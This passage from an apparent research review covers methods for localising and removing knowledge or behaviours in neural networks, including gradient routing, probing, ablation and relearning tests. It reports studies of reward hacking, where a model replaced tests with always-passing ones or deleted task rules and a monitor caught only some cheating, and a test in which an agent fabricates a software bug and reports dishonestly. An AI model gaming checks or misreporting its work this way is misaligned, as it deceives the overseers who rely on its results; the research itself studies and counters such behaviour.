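A model may also represent a preference without acting on it. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and lower food costs. They then wrote the beginning of its answer, choosing the option it had rejected. Immediately afterwards, the lens showed a strong "BUT", a sign that some part of the network represented the conflict with its earlier choice. The "BUT" hardly appeared when they had written the preferred option. Yet the model went on to argue for the rejected option in 88% of cases. It defended the prepared answer in only 3% of cases when that answer contained a factual error or gave another person a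 preference that clearly did not suit them.

The strongest evidence that such concepts affect behaviour comes from a training experiment with Haiku 4.5. The researchers interrupted the model during tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles. They trained it only on these reflections, not on how to continue the task. In later tests without interruptions, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more prominent in the lens. On one test, in which an agent has made up a software bug and must report on its progress, a dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after training. Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25. On a second test, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05 after training, and removing 63 such directions raised it only to 0.23.

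These concepts therefore help to produce the more honest reports. They may serve as a reminder of which rules apply, a description of the kind of assistant that is speaking or a score for possible answers. To show that they are an objective, researchers would have to find that the model assigns different values to several possible answers before it chooses, and that changing these values changes its choice but not its predictions about each answer. The lens also picks up "reward" and "bias" in a model with a planted objective, but finding a word for an objective doesn't show that a search uses it.

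### A channel for words the model could say

Gurnee and colleagues call the set of activations built from a few of these word directions the J-space. They compare it to the global workspace, a neuroscience theory in which many specialised brain processes share information through a small common store. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) reports that two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory questioned Anthropic while Gurnee and colleagues' paper was in progress, and that the paper changed partly in response. The paper claims that many parts of the network write to and read from a common channel, which is what matters for the three-way split. Ruthenis expected something similar, arguing that planners and heuristics need a shared format to look up the same concepts.

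One test is whether different computations read the same representation. In one experiment, prompts about France asked for its capital, its language or its continent. Swapping "France" for "China" in the activations made the model give the matching answer for China each time. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling its strength raised that to 101. It worked best for countries and worst for numbers. ROME would need a separate edit for each of these facts because it changes what the model has stored, whereas the swap changes only which stored facts the model looks up.

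Another test compared the J-space with the rest of the activations. For 90 questions with an unstated intermediate step, the researchers represented the step by averaging activations over other prompts that imply it, so the representation did not depend on the lens. They split this average into a part inside the J-space, with roughly 10–15% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping only the J-space part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in just 6% when they held the relevant J-space values fixed. This result is more informative than the tests in which the model names a concept, because the lens already selects directions by their effect on words.

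The weights also show signs of a shared channel. MLP blocks in the middle layers amplified the lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. The researchers identified a set of attention heads, 1% of those in these layers, that seemed to relay J-space content between positions. In one experiment, they inserted a concept into the activations and asked the model what it detected. Switching off these heads reduced the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while switching off the same number of random heads did not reduce it.

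But the model can use knowledge without passing it through the channel. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the activations for a Spanish passage, the model named French as the passage's language and, when asked for a famous author in that language, answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. It still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could detect an inserted French sentence. In another task, it broke lines at about the right length with no sign of a character count in the J-space, although a count appeared there when someone asked for it.

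They found a similar pattern when they removed the ten most active lens directions at each position, apart from those for words the model was about to say. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify sentiment, find answers in a text and do well on multiple-choice questions. The most extensive removal reduced its accuracy on questions with an intermediate step to nearly zero and made it worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at translating and writing sonnets. The J-space therefore seems to support tasks that combine information flexibly, while routine processing can happen without it.

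These results support a common channel, but they don't show that it connects a separate world model, planner and objective. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence that the rest of the network consists of self-contained modules. The channel carries facts such as "spider", plans such as "fight" and decisions such as "repeat" or "switch" in the same format. Their lens returns a list of words without showing how the words relate to each other. If it shows "apple", there may be an apple nearby, or the model may be trying to reach or avoid one. Mini and colleagues faced the same ambiguity with the location of the cheese.

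### Experiments that would tell the functions apart

Even a single word in the J-space may combine two functions. In one example, a user writes that their pain is gone after taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose. Before the user has asked for anything, the lens shows "unsafe" and "dangerous". With a standard dose of 1,000 milligrams, it shows "safe". When the lens is applied at the same point to the model before it was trained as an assistant, it shows words such as "pain" for both doses. Calling a dose "dangerous" predicts harm and also implies that the outcome is bad, so the word could belong to the world model or to the objective.

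To separate a prediction of harm from a score for possible replies, researchers could keep the medical facts the same and change only the model's goal. The model might advise the patient in one version and, in another, write a quiz that rewards correct answers about overdoses. Only the score should change between the two versions. Researchers could then keep the goal and change the dose, or keep both and change which replies are available. An activation that belongs to one function should respond only to the matching change.

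Using several methods on one model would also help. The studies so far used different models: Hase and colleagues edited facts in GPT-J, Merullo and colleagues removed flat components from OLMo-2, and Gurnee and colleagues read the J-space of Claude. If the flat components store facts that the model then passes through the J-space, removing them from OLMo-2 should make "spider" disappear from the lens in the question about webs. Supplying a text that names the animal should bring it back. If "spider" remained but the answer was wrong, the removal would have taken out the number of legs or the step that looks it up.

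The models with separate stores allow a similar check on the other two functions. An engineer could switch off Engram's table, put the necessary facts in the prompt and test whether the model still plans its rhymes and makes the same choices between outcomes. A change in those choices would suggest that the table holds preferences as well as knowledge, but only if a model trained to work with and without the table showed the same change.

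## Training methods that assign content to a chosen place

Moving facts into a database or a table takes some knowledge out of a language model's main weights, but training still determines where everything else goes. Gradient routing lets engineers choose in advance which parameters each training example may change, so that the network stores what it learns from that example in those parameters. Other methods train a network to compute a given variable at a given location, or reward it for dividing its work among modules. So far, researchers have mostly used these methods to separate topics and behaviours, rather than a world model, a search and an objective.

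### Gradient routing step by step

The engineer labels the training examples whose content should be removable, such as articles about biology, and divides the network's parameters into a part to keep and a part to remove. During training, the labelled examples update only the part to remove. After training, the engineer sets that part to zero and checks what the network can no longer do.

Ordinary gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient, which measures how the error Lᵢ on example i depends on that parameter. Gradient routing multiplies the gradients by two masks, aᵢ and bᵢ, which depend on the example's label:

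θ_K ← θ_K − η · aᵢ · ∂Lᵢ/∂θ_K

θ_D ← θ_D − η · bᵢ · ∂Lᵢ/∂θ_D

The learning rate η sets the step size. In ordinary training, both masks are 1. For a labelled example, aᵢ is 0 and bᵢ is 1. The network still uses all its parameters to compute its answer, so the masks affect only what it learns.

Suppose each part has a single parameter, the network's output is θ_K + θ_D, and the right output for biology is 1. The error is L = ½(1 − θ_K − θ_D)². Both parameters start at 0, and the learning rate η is 0.5. Both gradients are then −1, so one step of ordinary training raises each parameter to 0.5 and makes the output correct. Setting θ_D to zero leaves an output of 0.5, so half of what the network learned remains. With the masks on, θ_K stays at 0, while θ_D rises to 0.5, then 0.75, and approaches 1. Setting θ_D to zero then returns the output to 0.

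If the engineer missed a biology article, both its masks would be 1. If the network trains on it first, each parameter rises by 0.5. If it comes after two labelled articles, θ_D is already 0.75 and the remaining error is small, so each parameter rises by only 0.125. The kept part therefore learns less from the missed article. This is one way the designated part can take up content from unlabelled examples, an effect called absorption. Routing the labelled articles may therefore work better than deleting them, because after deletion the whole error would remain when the network reached the missed article.

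*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method and the idea of absorption. In one experiment, the researchers trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers, using the digits 0 to 4 to train the first half of this code and 5 to 9 to train the second. A new decoder that received only the second half could redraw the digits 5 to 9, but it produced nearly the same picture for all the digits from 0 to 4. In a language model with 303 million parameters, they routed only the word "California" to a single number in the residual stream. Words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that number, so routing one word had localised a broader topic.

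*Gradient Routing* masked the error signal as it passed back through chosen activations, which made the models worse in general. A reply under the LessWrong post acknowledges that performance on children's stories suffered "a lot" and suggests masking the parameters' gradients instead, as in the formulas above.

### Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) made this change in a method called Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM), which treats three kinds of text differently.

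| Text | Parameters the network uses | Parameters the text updates |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Designated part |
| Unlabelled | All | All |
| Labelled as something else | Kept part | Kept part |

Without the step in the last row, the part of the network that is kept could come to depend on the designated parameters, which the engineer will later remove.

The researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. In each layer, they designated one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. An automatic classifier identified the biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. The researchers treated 10% of the remaining text as labelled and 90% as unlabelled.

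The experiment compared SGTM with two ways of filtering the training data. A weak filter deleted the biology articles, and a strict one also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. SGTM removed more biology knowledge than either filter, leaving the model worse at predicting biology at any given level of general performance. In final performance on medicine, chemistry and the environment, the SGTM model was better than the strictly filtered model but worse than the weakly filtered one.

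The method led to slightly worse performance on general topics than ordinary training, equivalent to losing about 5% of the training compute. Both models trained on filtered data did better than the ordinary one on general topics, because the compute saved on biology was used to train them on other text.

Shilov and colleagues studied the effect of wrong labels by training models on English and Spanish stories and trying to remove the models' knowledge of Spanish. When they left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens, the model's Spanish after removal was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained on all the English and 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. With a filter, this figure would be 100%, because the model would learn from every example the filter missed. In their largest model, with 64 million parameters, the figure stayed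 between 0.5% and 2% as long as no more than 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. It was higher in smaller models.

Shilov and colleagues call this ratio leakage. It measures misplaced content, in this case Spanish in the kept part, rather than information crossing an interface. Because the ratio is based on performance, it would not increase if the kept part stored Spanish that it could not use after removal.

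Shilov and colleagues then retrained the Wikipedia models on biology to see how quickly each could match an unfiltered model. A model treated with RMU, a method meant to remove knowledge from a trained model, needed 50 steps. The SGTM and strictly filtered models each needed 350, and the weakly filtered model needed 325. SGTM's weaker general performance may partly explain its slow recovery. When they stopped training a weakly filtered model early, so that its general performance was equally poor, the later stages of its recovery matched SGTM's.

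### One module for each kind of data

SGTM removes a single topic, but an engineer may want to switch several on and off independently. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) for this purpose. GRAM gives every MLP block a small additional module for each category of data. The rest of the network is a core that is always on.

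The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters. Its core learned from 16 billion tokens of web text, scientific papers and code. The model also had four modules, each a tenth as wide as the core's MLP block, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each of these topics had about 40 million tokens of training data. A batch of virology papers used the core and the virology module. It always updated the module but updated the core only with probability 0.5. A higher probability lets the core learn more from these papers but makes the separation less complete. In a fifth of the core batches, a randomly chosen module was also on, so that the core would work with or without the modules.

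Roland and colleagues report performance as a compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needs to do equally well. In a small model trained on children's stories, the ratio was 0.95 for topics whose module was on. For stories about a deadline, it was 0.61 with their module off, compared with 0.65 for a model not trained on those stories. The ratio can't fall to zero because much of what helps to predict a story about a deadline also applies to other stories. Switching modules on and off had little effect on the remaining topics. The core scored 0.94, compared with 0.96 for separately filtered models.

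The 800-million-parameter model also performed about as well as filtered models. Training it took a fifth of the compute, because filtering would have required five models, one trained on only the core data and one for each category. The virology module worked equally well when the other three were on. Gradually increasing a module's contribution from zero to full strength restored the matching ability without changing performance on core data.

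Roland and colleagues also trained a core model without data from the four categories, froze it, and then trained a small adapter for each category. Most results matched GRAM's, although the adapters usually interfered with each other when several were on. The methods differed more when half the training data had no labels. The compute ratio for removed topics was then 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with either filtering or adapters, so routing is most useful when engineers can't label everything.

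In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between kept and removed topics grew with model size. The trend is less certain at the two largest sizes because the researchers trained only one model at each. They also caution that perhaps no method can cleanly remove a topic that overlaps heavily with one the engineer wants to keep.

### Removing a behaviour

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses routing against reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its developers did not intend. The method, GRAFT, adds two adapters of equal size to each MLP block of an existing language model and leaves the original weights unchanged.

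In the largest reinforcement learning experiment, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers into a target number. It returned one program containing its answer and another that tested it, and earned the reward if the test passed. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by deleting the rule that each number must appear exactly once, or by changing the problem. A monitor detected only the first kind of cheating.

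The two adapters received these updates, where each term is the gradient from one set of attempts:

kept adapter: unflagged + 0 × flagged + anchor

designated adapter: unflagged + 2 × flagged

The factor of 2 makes up for the update that the kept adapter doesn't receive. Without it, training would reinforce flagged behaviour only half as strongly, so the monitor would indirectly penalise that behaviour. In GRAFT, the monitor affects where the network stores a behaviour but not how much reward the behaviour earns, so training doesn't favour cheating that the monitor misses.

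| Model | Attempts with cheating |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| GRAFT, both adapters on | up to 38% |
| GRAFT, designated adapter removed | 1.6% |
| Both adapters trained without routing, one removed | about 22% |
| Penalty for cheating that the monitor detects | about 26% |

The comparison without routing shows that removing an arbitrary half of the new parameters is not enough. The penalty stopped the model from replacing the test, but the model learned to delete the rule instead. After removal, the GRAFT model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the original model's in a version of the task where cheating is impossible.

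Both adapters are always on in the main task, so the anchor term is needed to train the kept adapter to work without the designated one. It comes from a second environment, in which Ward and colleagues trained the model on programming problems that offered no way to cheat, with only the kept adapter on. Leaving out this environment made no significant difference in the number task. Leaving out the anchor did more harm in experiments with a model of 135 million parameters, where the anchor was the original task with a penalty for detected cheating. In those experiments, performance on the intended task fell to nearly zero in two of six environments and below that of the untrained model in a third.

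### Why unlabelled examples may end up in the designated part

Ward and colleagues describe three ways GRAFT could keep undetected cheating out of the kept adapter. One is that the model may never try it, because the detected kind already earns the reward. This happened in the number task, where the undetectable kinds stayed at or below their original rate, so that result provides little evidence about where the network would have stored them.

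The second possibility is inoculation. If the designated adapter has already made undetected cheating likely, further examples of such cheating produce only small updates. The two-parameter example shows this effect, since θ_D had already corrected most of the error when the unlabelled article arrived. The third is absorption in a narrower sense, in which the designated adapter receives a larger share of each update because it already contains features relevant to cheating.

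A supervised experiment rules out the first explanation because its training examples were fixed. Ward and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on recorded attempts at programming tasks. Half of the attempts involved cheating, but only a fifth of those had labels. They then instructed the trained models to cheat on 99 new tasks. The GRAFT model never did, whereas a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30% of tasks and one trained without routing cheated on about 80%. Without the instruction, most methods produced little cheating and GRAFT's advantage was less clear. Each method had only one training run.

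The evidence for absorption in the narrower sense is mixed. Shilov and colleagues measured how strongly unmasked text changed each part of a trained model, relative to the size of that part's parameters. Spanish text mainly changed the designated part, but it changed the kept part almost as much as English text did. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the changes may matter as well as their size. In exploratory experiments with small models, Ward and colleagues did not find a strong difference of this kind between their adapters.

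Cloud and colleagues also compared their method with DEMix, which uses only one module per layer for each text. DEMix removed the targeted content only when every story containing it was labelled. This fits the idea that the designated part must be active during unlabelled examples, so that it can reduce their error before the kept part learns to.

Problems can also arise when the designated part of a network stores more than the labelled content. Unflagged attempts update both of GRAFT's adapters, so some of the intended skill may end up in the designated adapter and be lost when that adapter is removed. Absorption also depends on how the network groups its content, which may not match the division an engineer wants. Cheating by replacing a test might share features with deleting a rule, so a module trained on one could absorb the other. But a module meant to hold only an objective might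 also absorb the part of the world model needed to pursue it.

### Training a network to match a diagram

Interchange intervention training specifies what a chosen part of the network must compute, whereas gradient routing only controls which parts an example can update. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) start with a diagram of the variables in an algorithm and choose a place in the network for each one. They then train the network using the same exchanges of activations that are used to test a trained network for causal abstraction.

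For a variable V, the program copies the activations assigned to V from a run on a source input s into a run on a base input b, and compares the result with what the algorithm would output after the same exchange:

error = Σ Loss(algorithm(b, with V from s), network(b, with V from s)).

If this error is zero for all pairs of inputs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network at that place.

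In a small example, a network should output "true" only if both of its inputs are true. Its first neuron computes 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and its second computes 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂, where "true" counts as 1 and "false" as 0. The network outputs "true" if the two neurons add up to more than 1, which gives the right answer for every input. The researchers assigned the first input's truth value to the first neuron. Exchanging that neuron's activation on the base input (true, true) for its activation on the source input (true, false) should therefore change nothing, since the first input is true in both. But the first neuron also holds some information about the second input, so its activation drops from 0.5 to 0.45, the sum drops from 1.05 to 1, and the answer becomes "false". Before training, 26 of the 32 possible exchanges gave the algorithm's answer, and after one training step they all did.

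This error therefore penalises some kinds of misplaced content. On the grid of apples and pears, suppose the activations assigned to the objective also carry a route for the current map. Copying them into a run on another map would bring in the wrong route, and training would penalise this if it changed the agent's moves. Training would not penalise a copy that doesn't affect behaviour on the training inputs. It could also miss interactions between variables, because Geiger and colleagues' loss exchanges one variable at a time.

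One test of interchange training used images of four handwritten digits, in which the top left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. The training images left out certain digits in certain positions. On test images with the missing combinations, ordinary training gave 0% accuracy and interchange training gave 93.9%. On the same images, the share of exchanges that matched the algorithm rose from 20.6% to 94.9%.

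Another of their experiments comes closer to separating an objective from a world model. A network received a picture of a grid and a command, such as to walk to a small red circle, and had to produce a sequence of actions. The researchers assigned the target's size, colour and shape to three blocks of 25 activations, and the horizontal and vertical distances to the target to two blocks of 50. For commands with new combinations involving size, the share of exactly correct action sequences rose from 41.7% to 65.7%, and the share of matching exchanges rose from 35.6% to 65.2%. For action sequences of new lengths, only 4.8% of exchanges matched, so the intended structure was mostly missing there.

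The target's properties resemble an objective, but the command supplies them, so the network doesn't have to learn one. The distances already combine the target with the layout of the grid. The diagram computes the actions directly from the distances and the command, without comparing plans, so the experiment provides no evidence about a separate search.

The engineer also has to choose suitable places in the network. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) notes that different assignments of the diagram to the network can give different results. In the digit task, Geiger and colleagues found that the method didn't work in layers near the output. A larger obstacle for a capable agent is that someone must supply the correct behaviour after every exchange. An engineer can do this for a small grid by writing a program with M, S and U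 and using its moves as the answers, but not for a task that nobody can program.

### Losses that reward modules

Some methods need neither labels nor a diagram. One uses a clusterability loss, which trains a network to concentrate its strong connections within groups of neurons. Roland and colleagues cite a study by Golechha and others in which this loss produced smaller circuits but did not make the groups more specialised by task.

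Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, reward specialised use instead of specialised connections. They divide a layer into modules and keep only the module with the strongest activation for each input. The strengths also give a probability q(x) for each module, and the training program adds this term to the task's error:

average of H(q(x)) − H(average of q(x)),

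where the entropy H measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. The first part favours a clear choice for each input, and the second favours using all modules across many inputs. With four modules, the term is 0 if every input uses the same one, and also 0 if each input gives every module a probability of one quarter. It falls to −ln 4, or about −1.39, when each input clearly selects one module and all four are selected equally often.

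On a set of images from 100 classes, the resulting network was about one percentage point less accurate than an ordinary one. Related classes, such as different breeds of dog, shared a module about three times as often as chance would predict. The researchers also trained a version with all modules active and then tried to use one module at a time. These modules had specialised too, but they depended on each other and did not work well alone.

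A network can use all its modules equally without the modules specialising. In a mixture of experts, a router sends each input to a few of several parallel blocks, called experts. Li, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Routing in Gradient Space* that a router could balance the use of experts perfectly by choosing them at random, but its choices would contain no information about the task.

They trained such networks on mixtures of five to eight text-classification tasks. They measured specialisation as the share of each expert's total gradient that came from its most important task. Losses that reward balanced use made the load more even but hardly changed this share compared with ordinary training. Their own method rewards the router for grouping examples whose gradients point in similar directions. Suppose it has to divide three examples with gradients of length 1 between two experts.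 The similarity is 0.9 between the first two gradients and 0.2 between either of them and the third. Putting the first two examples together scores 2.9, while any other pair scores 2.2. With this method, experts specialised more by task, and accuracy was about 1.1 percentage points higher than with ordinary training.

### From topics to functions

All these modules specialise in topics, tasks or behaviours. A virology paper can teach facts about viruses, ways of solving problems and views on which results are worth having, and GRAM may store all of this in one module. Turner (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, motivates the method with the example of a model that should help with machine learning research but think less about human psychology. The model learns psychology as part of its general world model, so routing would divide the world model by subject without separating it from the search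 or the objective.

GRAFT's designated adapter is equally hard to classify. It could contain the knowledge that the model can edit the test, a procedure for finding a weakness, or a preference for passing the test over solving the problem. Ward and colleagues tried the adapter on other programming problems, where the model could cheat by writing the expected answers into its program. The model cheated in 39.6% of attempts with both adapters on, compared with 11.5% for the original model and 9.9% after the designated adapter was removed, so the adapter contained more than the trick of editing the test. But in four of five other variants, which differed more from the training task, the adapter barely raised the cheating rate, so it may not contain a general objective.

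Cloud and colleagues ran an experiment that came closer to separating objectives. Their agent moved around a five-by-five grid with two special squares, a diamond and a ghost, and the supervisor wanted it to reach the diamond. The network had an expert for each special square. When the agent reached one whose type the supervisor could see, training updated only the matching expert. With labels for 5% of the squares, using only the diamond expert worked about as well as ordinary training with six times as many labels.

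This experiment varied the goal and kept the rules of movement the same. However, each expert received the whole grid and could learn its own map and route-finding method as well as its target. An engineer could switch between diamonds and ghosts, but there is no evidence that either expert would work with a third target.

A core like GRAM's might reduce this duplication. Suppose an agent seeks apples, pears or cherries on the same map. Every example would update the core, but only examples with the matching goal would update each fruit's module. The map and the search are useful for all three goals, so training could store them once in the core. But the apple module could still store directions to where apples usually grow, as U did in the grid example.

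Keeping the goal fixed and varying the environment has the opposite weakness. If the agent seeks apples on three maps, with a module for each map, the core could contain both the search and the preference for apples, because nothing in training would distinguish the two.

Combining the two designs would be more informative. With three fruits and three maps, an example in which the agent seeks pears on the second map would update the pear module, the second map's module and the core. The engineer would leave one of the nine combinations out of training, then test the agent on it with the two matching modules switched on. If the pear module contained directions for particular maps, the agent should do badly on a map where it had never looked for pears. It should also do badly if the core had memorised each combination. None of the gradient routing studies described here used this design, though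 Cloud and colleagues cite work in robotics by Devin and others that assigns modules by type of task.

Engineers could also mask each error term separately instead of masking whole examples. An error in predicting the next square would update only M, and an error in predicting the reward would update only U. Ha and Schmidhuber achieved something similar for M by training their modules in sequence and using the reward only in the last stage. Masks would give the same separation while training all parts at once, but M's accuracy would still depend on which experiences the agent collects.

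The search has no obvious error term of its own, because any of the three parts can cause a bad plan. In the combined design, the search would share the core with everything else that never varies, including rules that hold on every map and preferences that apply to every fruit, such as the small penalty per step that favoured short routes in Sokoban. To move these rules and preferences out of the core, the engineer would have to vary them too and give each its own module.

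## Tests for content in the wrong part

Gradient routing can direct what a network learns to a chosen module, but an engineer still has to check that the content is there and nowhere else. The engineer can test this by trying to read the content from a module, switching the module off, retraining it, swapping it for another, or making it too small to hold the content. Researchers developed most of these tests for facts, topics and planted behaviours, so any judgement of how well they would work for a world model, a search and an objective is partly inference.

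### Probes and their controls

Suppose a probe can predict the nearest apple's location from U's activations. U may contain part of the map, but the probe is also trained, so it may have learned the answer itself. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe for parts of speech, which could memorise that "walk" is a verb without using any information about the word's role in the sentence.

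Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check whether a probe's accuracy reflects the activations or the probe's own ability to learn the task. They give every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "walk" might always count as an adjective, and train the same type of probe on these labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. A probe that scores 97% on the real labels and 95% on the random ones has a selectivity of only 2 points, so its high score is weak evidence that the activations contain grammar. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than probes with hidden layers, at similar accuracy.

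The control task can also mislead. According to *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), the best strategy on it is pure memorisation, because "love" always has the same label there, whereas in real text it can be a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one type of probe looked the least selective because it scored 74.48% on a control task, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. An alternative is to measure how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), this number stayed stable across ten probe settings, but accuracy did not.

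Whether content counts as present also depends on the reader. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use the example of an opponent's encrypted plans. In classical information theory, the messages contain a lot of information about the plans, but somebody who can't break the code learns nothing from them. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family V of readers, such as all linear probes:

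I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

H_V(Y) is the lowest average uncertainty about Y that a reader in the family can reach without X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest it can reach with X. Suppose two activations in M are independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the apple is on the left exactly when they differ. Without the activations, the uncertainty about the apple's side is 1 bit. A linear probe can't use the activations to reduce that uncertainty, so they contain 0 bits of usable information for it. A probe with a hidden layer can compare the two activations, so they contain 1 bit of usable information for that probe. If S has a hidden layer, it can use information that the linear probe missed.

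### Content that a probe can read but the network does not use

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a 12-layer network that counts shapes in an image. The network divides the image into patches and keeps a summary token, from which it produces its answer. In the final layers, a linear probe could read the total count with over 90% accuracy from a patch containing a shape. But copying these activations from an image with two shapes into a run on an image with one didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, probes could barely read the count from such a patch, but copying its activations in the same way changed the answer from one to two.

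A probe can also draw on several features when the network uses only some of them. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model that they had instructed to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. They divided the model's activations into 16,384 features using a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. They ranked the features twice, once by how closely each matched the probe's direction and once by how much the model's answer responded to it. Only 2 features were in the top 16 of both rankings.

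Removing 16 features that ranked high on longer versions of both lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 such features changed 27%. Removing features that only the probe relied on changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The gap was narrower on data not used for the ranking, where removing the shared features changed 12.2% of the answers and removing the probe-only features changed 8.5%.

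Unused content still matters for the three-way split. If M's activations contain the old objective but S does not use it, the present agent behaves as it should, but a new S that an engineer attaches later may use that objective.

### Ablation and compensation

A module may contain the content even if switching it off has no effect, because the rest of the network may compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that switching off one attention layer of a language model led another layer to compensate, even in models trained without dropout (randomly switching off parts during training). *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this for single attention heads, including those of a billion-parameter model on a million tokens. Many heads in later layers showed some compensation, but it was usually incomplete.

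Suppose an attention head adds 2 points to the score of the correct word, and other heads add an extra 1.5 points when that head is switched off. The score then falls by only 0.5, so a researcher who looks only at the output will underestimate the head's contribution by three quarters. Similarly, if M contains a second search, it could compensate when S is switched off, making it look as though S had done little.

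The result also depends on what replaces the removed activations. A researcher can replace them with zeros, their average, or activations from another input. Zeros may be values that never occur there in ordinary use, so the damage may come from the unusual input rather than from the missing content. A large effect therefore doesn't prove that the content was in the module.

### Relearning compared with a network that never had the content

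A relearning test can detect content that a network retains but no longer shows. The engineer trains the network on the content it is supposed to lack and compares its progress with that of an oracle, a network of the same design whose training data never included that content. If the tested network learns faster, it has probably kept some of that content. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) supports this principle with results on medical terms. Language models learned facts they already knew latently at a rate of up to 21.1% per epoch (one pass through the training data), compared with 9.7% for other facts.

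Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, show that two networks can behave alike and still differ in what they retain. They trained a language model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and an oracle of the same size on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs in both languages until the difference between their outputs was close to zero. They also trained a randomly initialised network to copy the oracle.

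All three networks were then trained on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model recovered quickly, while the network that had started from random parameters learned about as slowly as the oracle. The researchers found the same pattern with multiplication and division. Comparing the networks' outputs before this retraining would not have shown that the formerly bilingual model still retained knowledge of Korean.

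Many methods for removing knowledge leave most of it behind. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy for every method it tested on knowledge from pretraining. Models that never learned the content are much harder to retrain on it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of retraining. Using a similar retraining test, Shilov and colleagues found that SGTM removed biology knowledge more thoroughly than RMU.

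Testing a model can also teach it the content that the test is meant to detect. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Phi-1.5 on multiple-choice questions about some invented authors, then asked it about others. Its accuracy on the other authors rose significantly, although Phi-1.5 was created before any of them were invented. The questions must have contained patterns that helped the model answer. An oracle would reveal this error, because its accuracy would rise too.

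Training on only a few examples is less likely to teach the model much. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model scored 64.4% on biology questions originally, 29.9% after RMU, and 62.4% after further training on five examples of text it was supposed to keep. Five examples could hardly teach that much biology, so most of the knowledge must have remained after RMU.

The results of a relearning test also depend on how the comparison is made. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) warns that gains are hard to interpret when the networks start at different accuracies, and compares versions that start at nearly the same level. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026), the advantage of previously learned items was largest early on and then faded, so a researcher who checked only at the end might miss it. Feng and colleagues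 found that relearning usually took fewer examples when the examples were in the same format as the data used to remove the content. A researcher who doesn't know that format may conclude too early that the content is gone.

For an objective, the main obstacle is training the oracle. An engineer can leave Korean out of the training data, but leaving out a preference is harder because perhaps nobody knows which examples produced it. Training an oracle for a large model also costs as much as training the model itself.

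### What a swap should change

Before swapping one module, an engineer should know which results would count as a failure. For the grid agent, the engineer would look for the following results.

| Replacement | What should change | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| An objective U for another fruit | Where the agent goes | M's predictions and the agent's skill at reaching its target |
| A world model M of another map | The routes | Which fruit the agent prefers |
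| A search S that looks further ahead | How good the plans are | M's predictions and the score of any given complete plan |

Separately trained modules often don't fit together, because each network represents the same facts in its own way. *Lost but not erased* (2026) studied speech models that had learned one language and then switched to another, to find which layers made it easier to relearn the first. The researchers swapped groups of layers between these models and models of the second language. To make the transplanted layers fit, they trained only the first and last parts of those layers for 2,000 steps on the second language, keeping everything else frozen. They then tested how fast the combined model relearned the first language.

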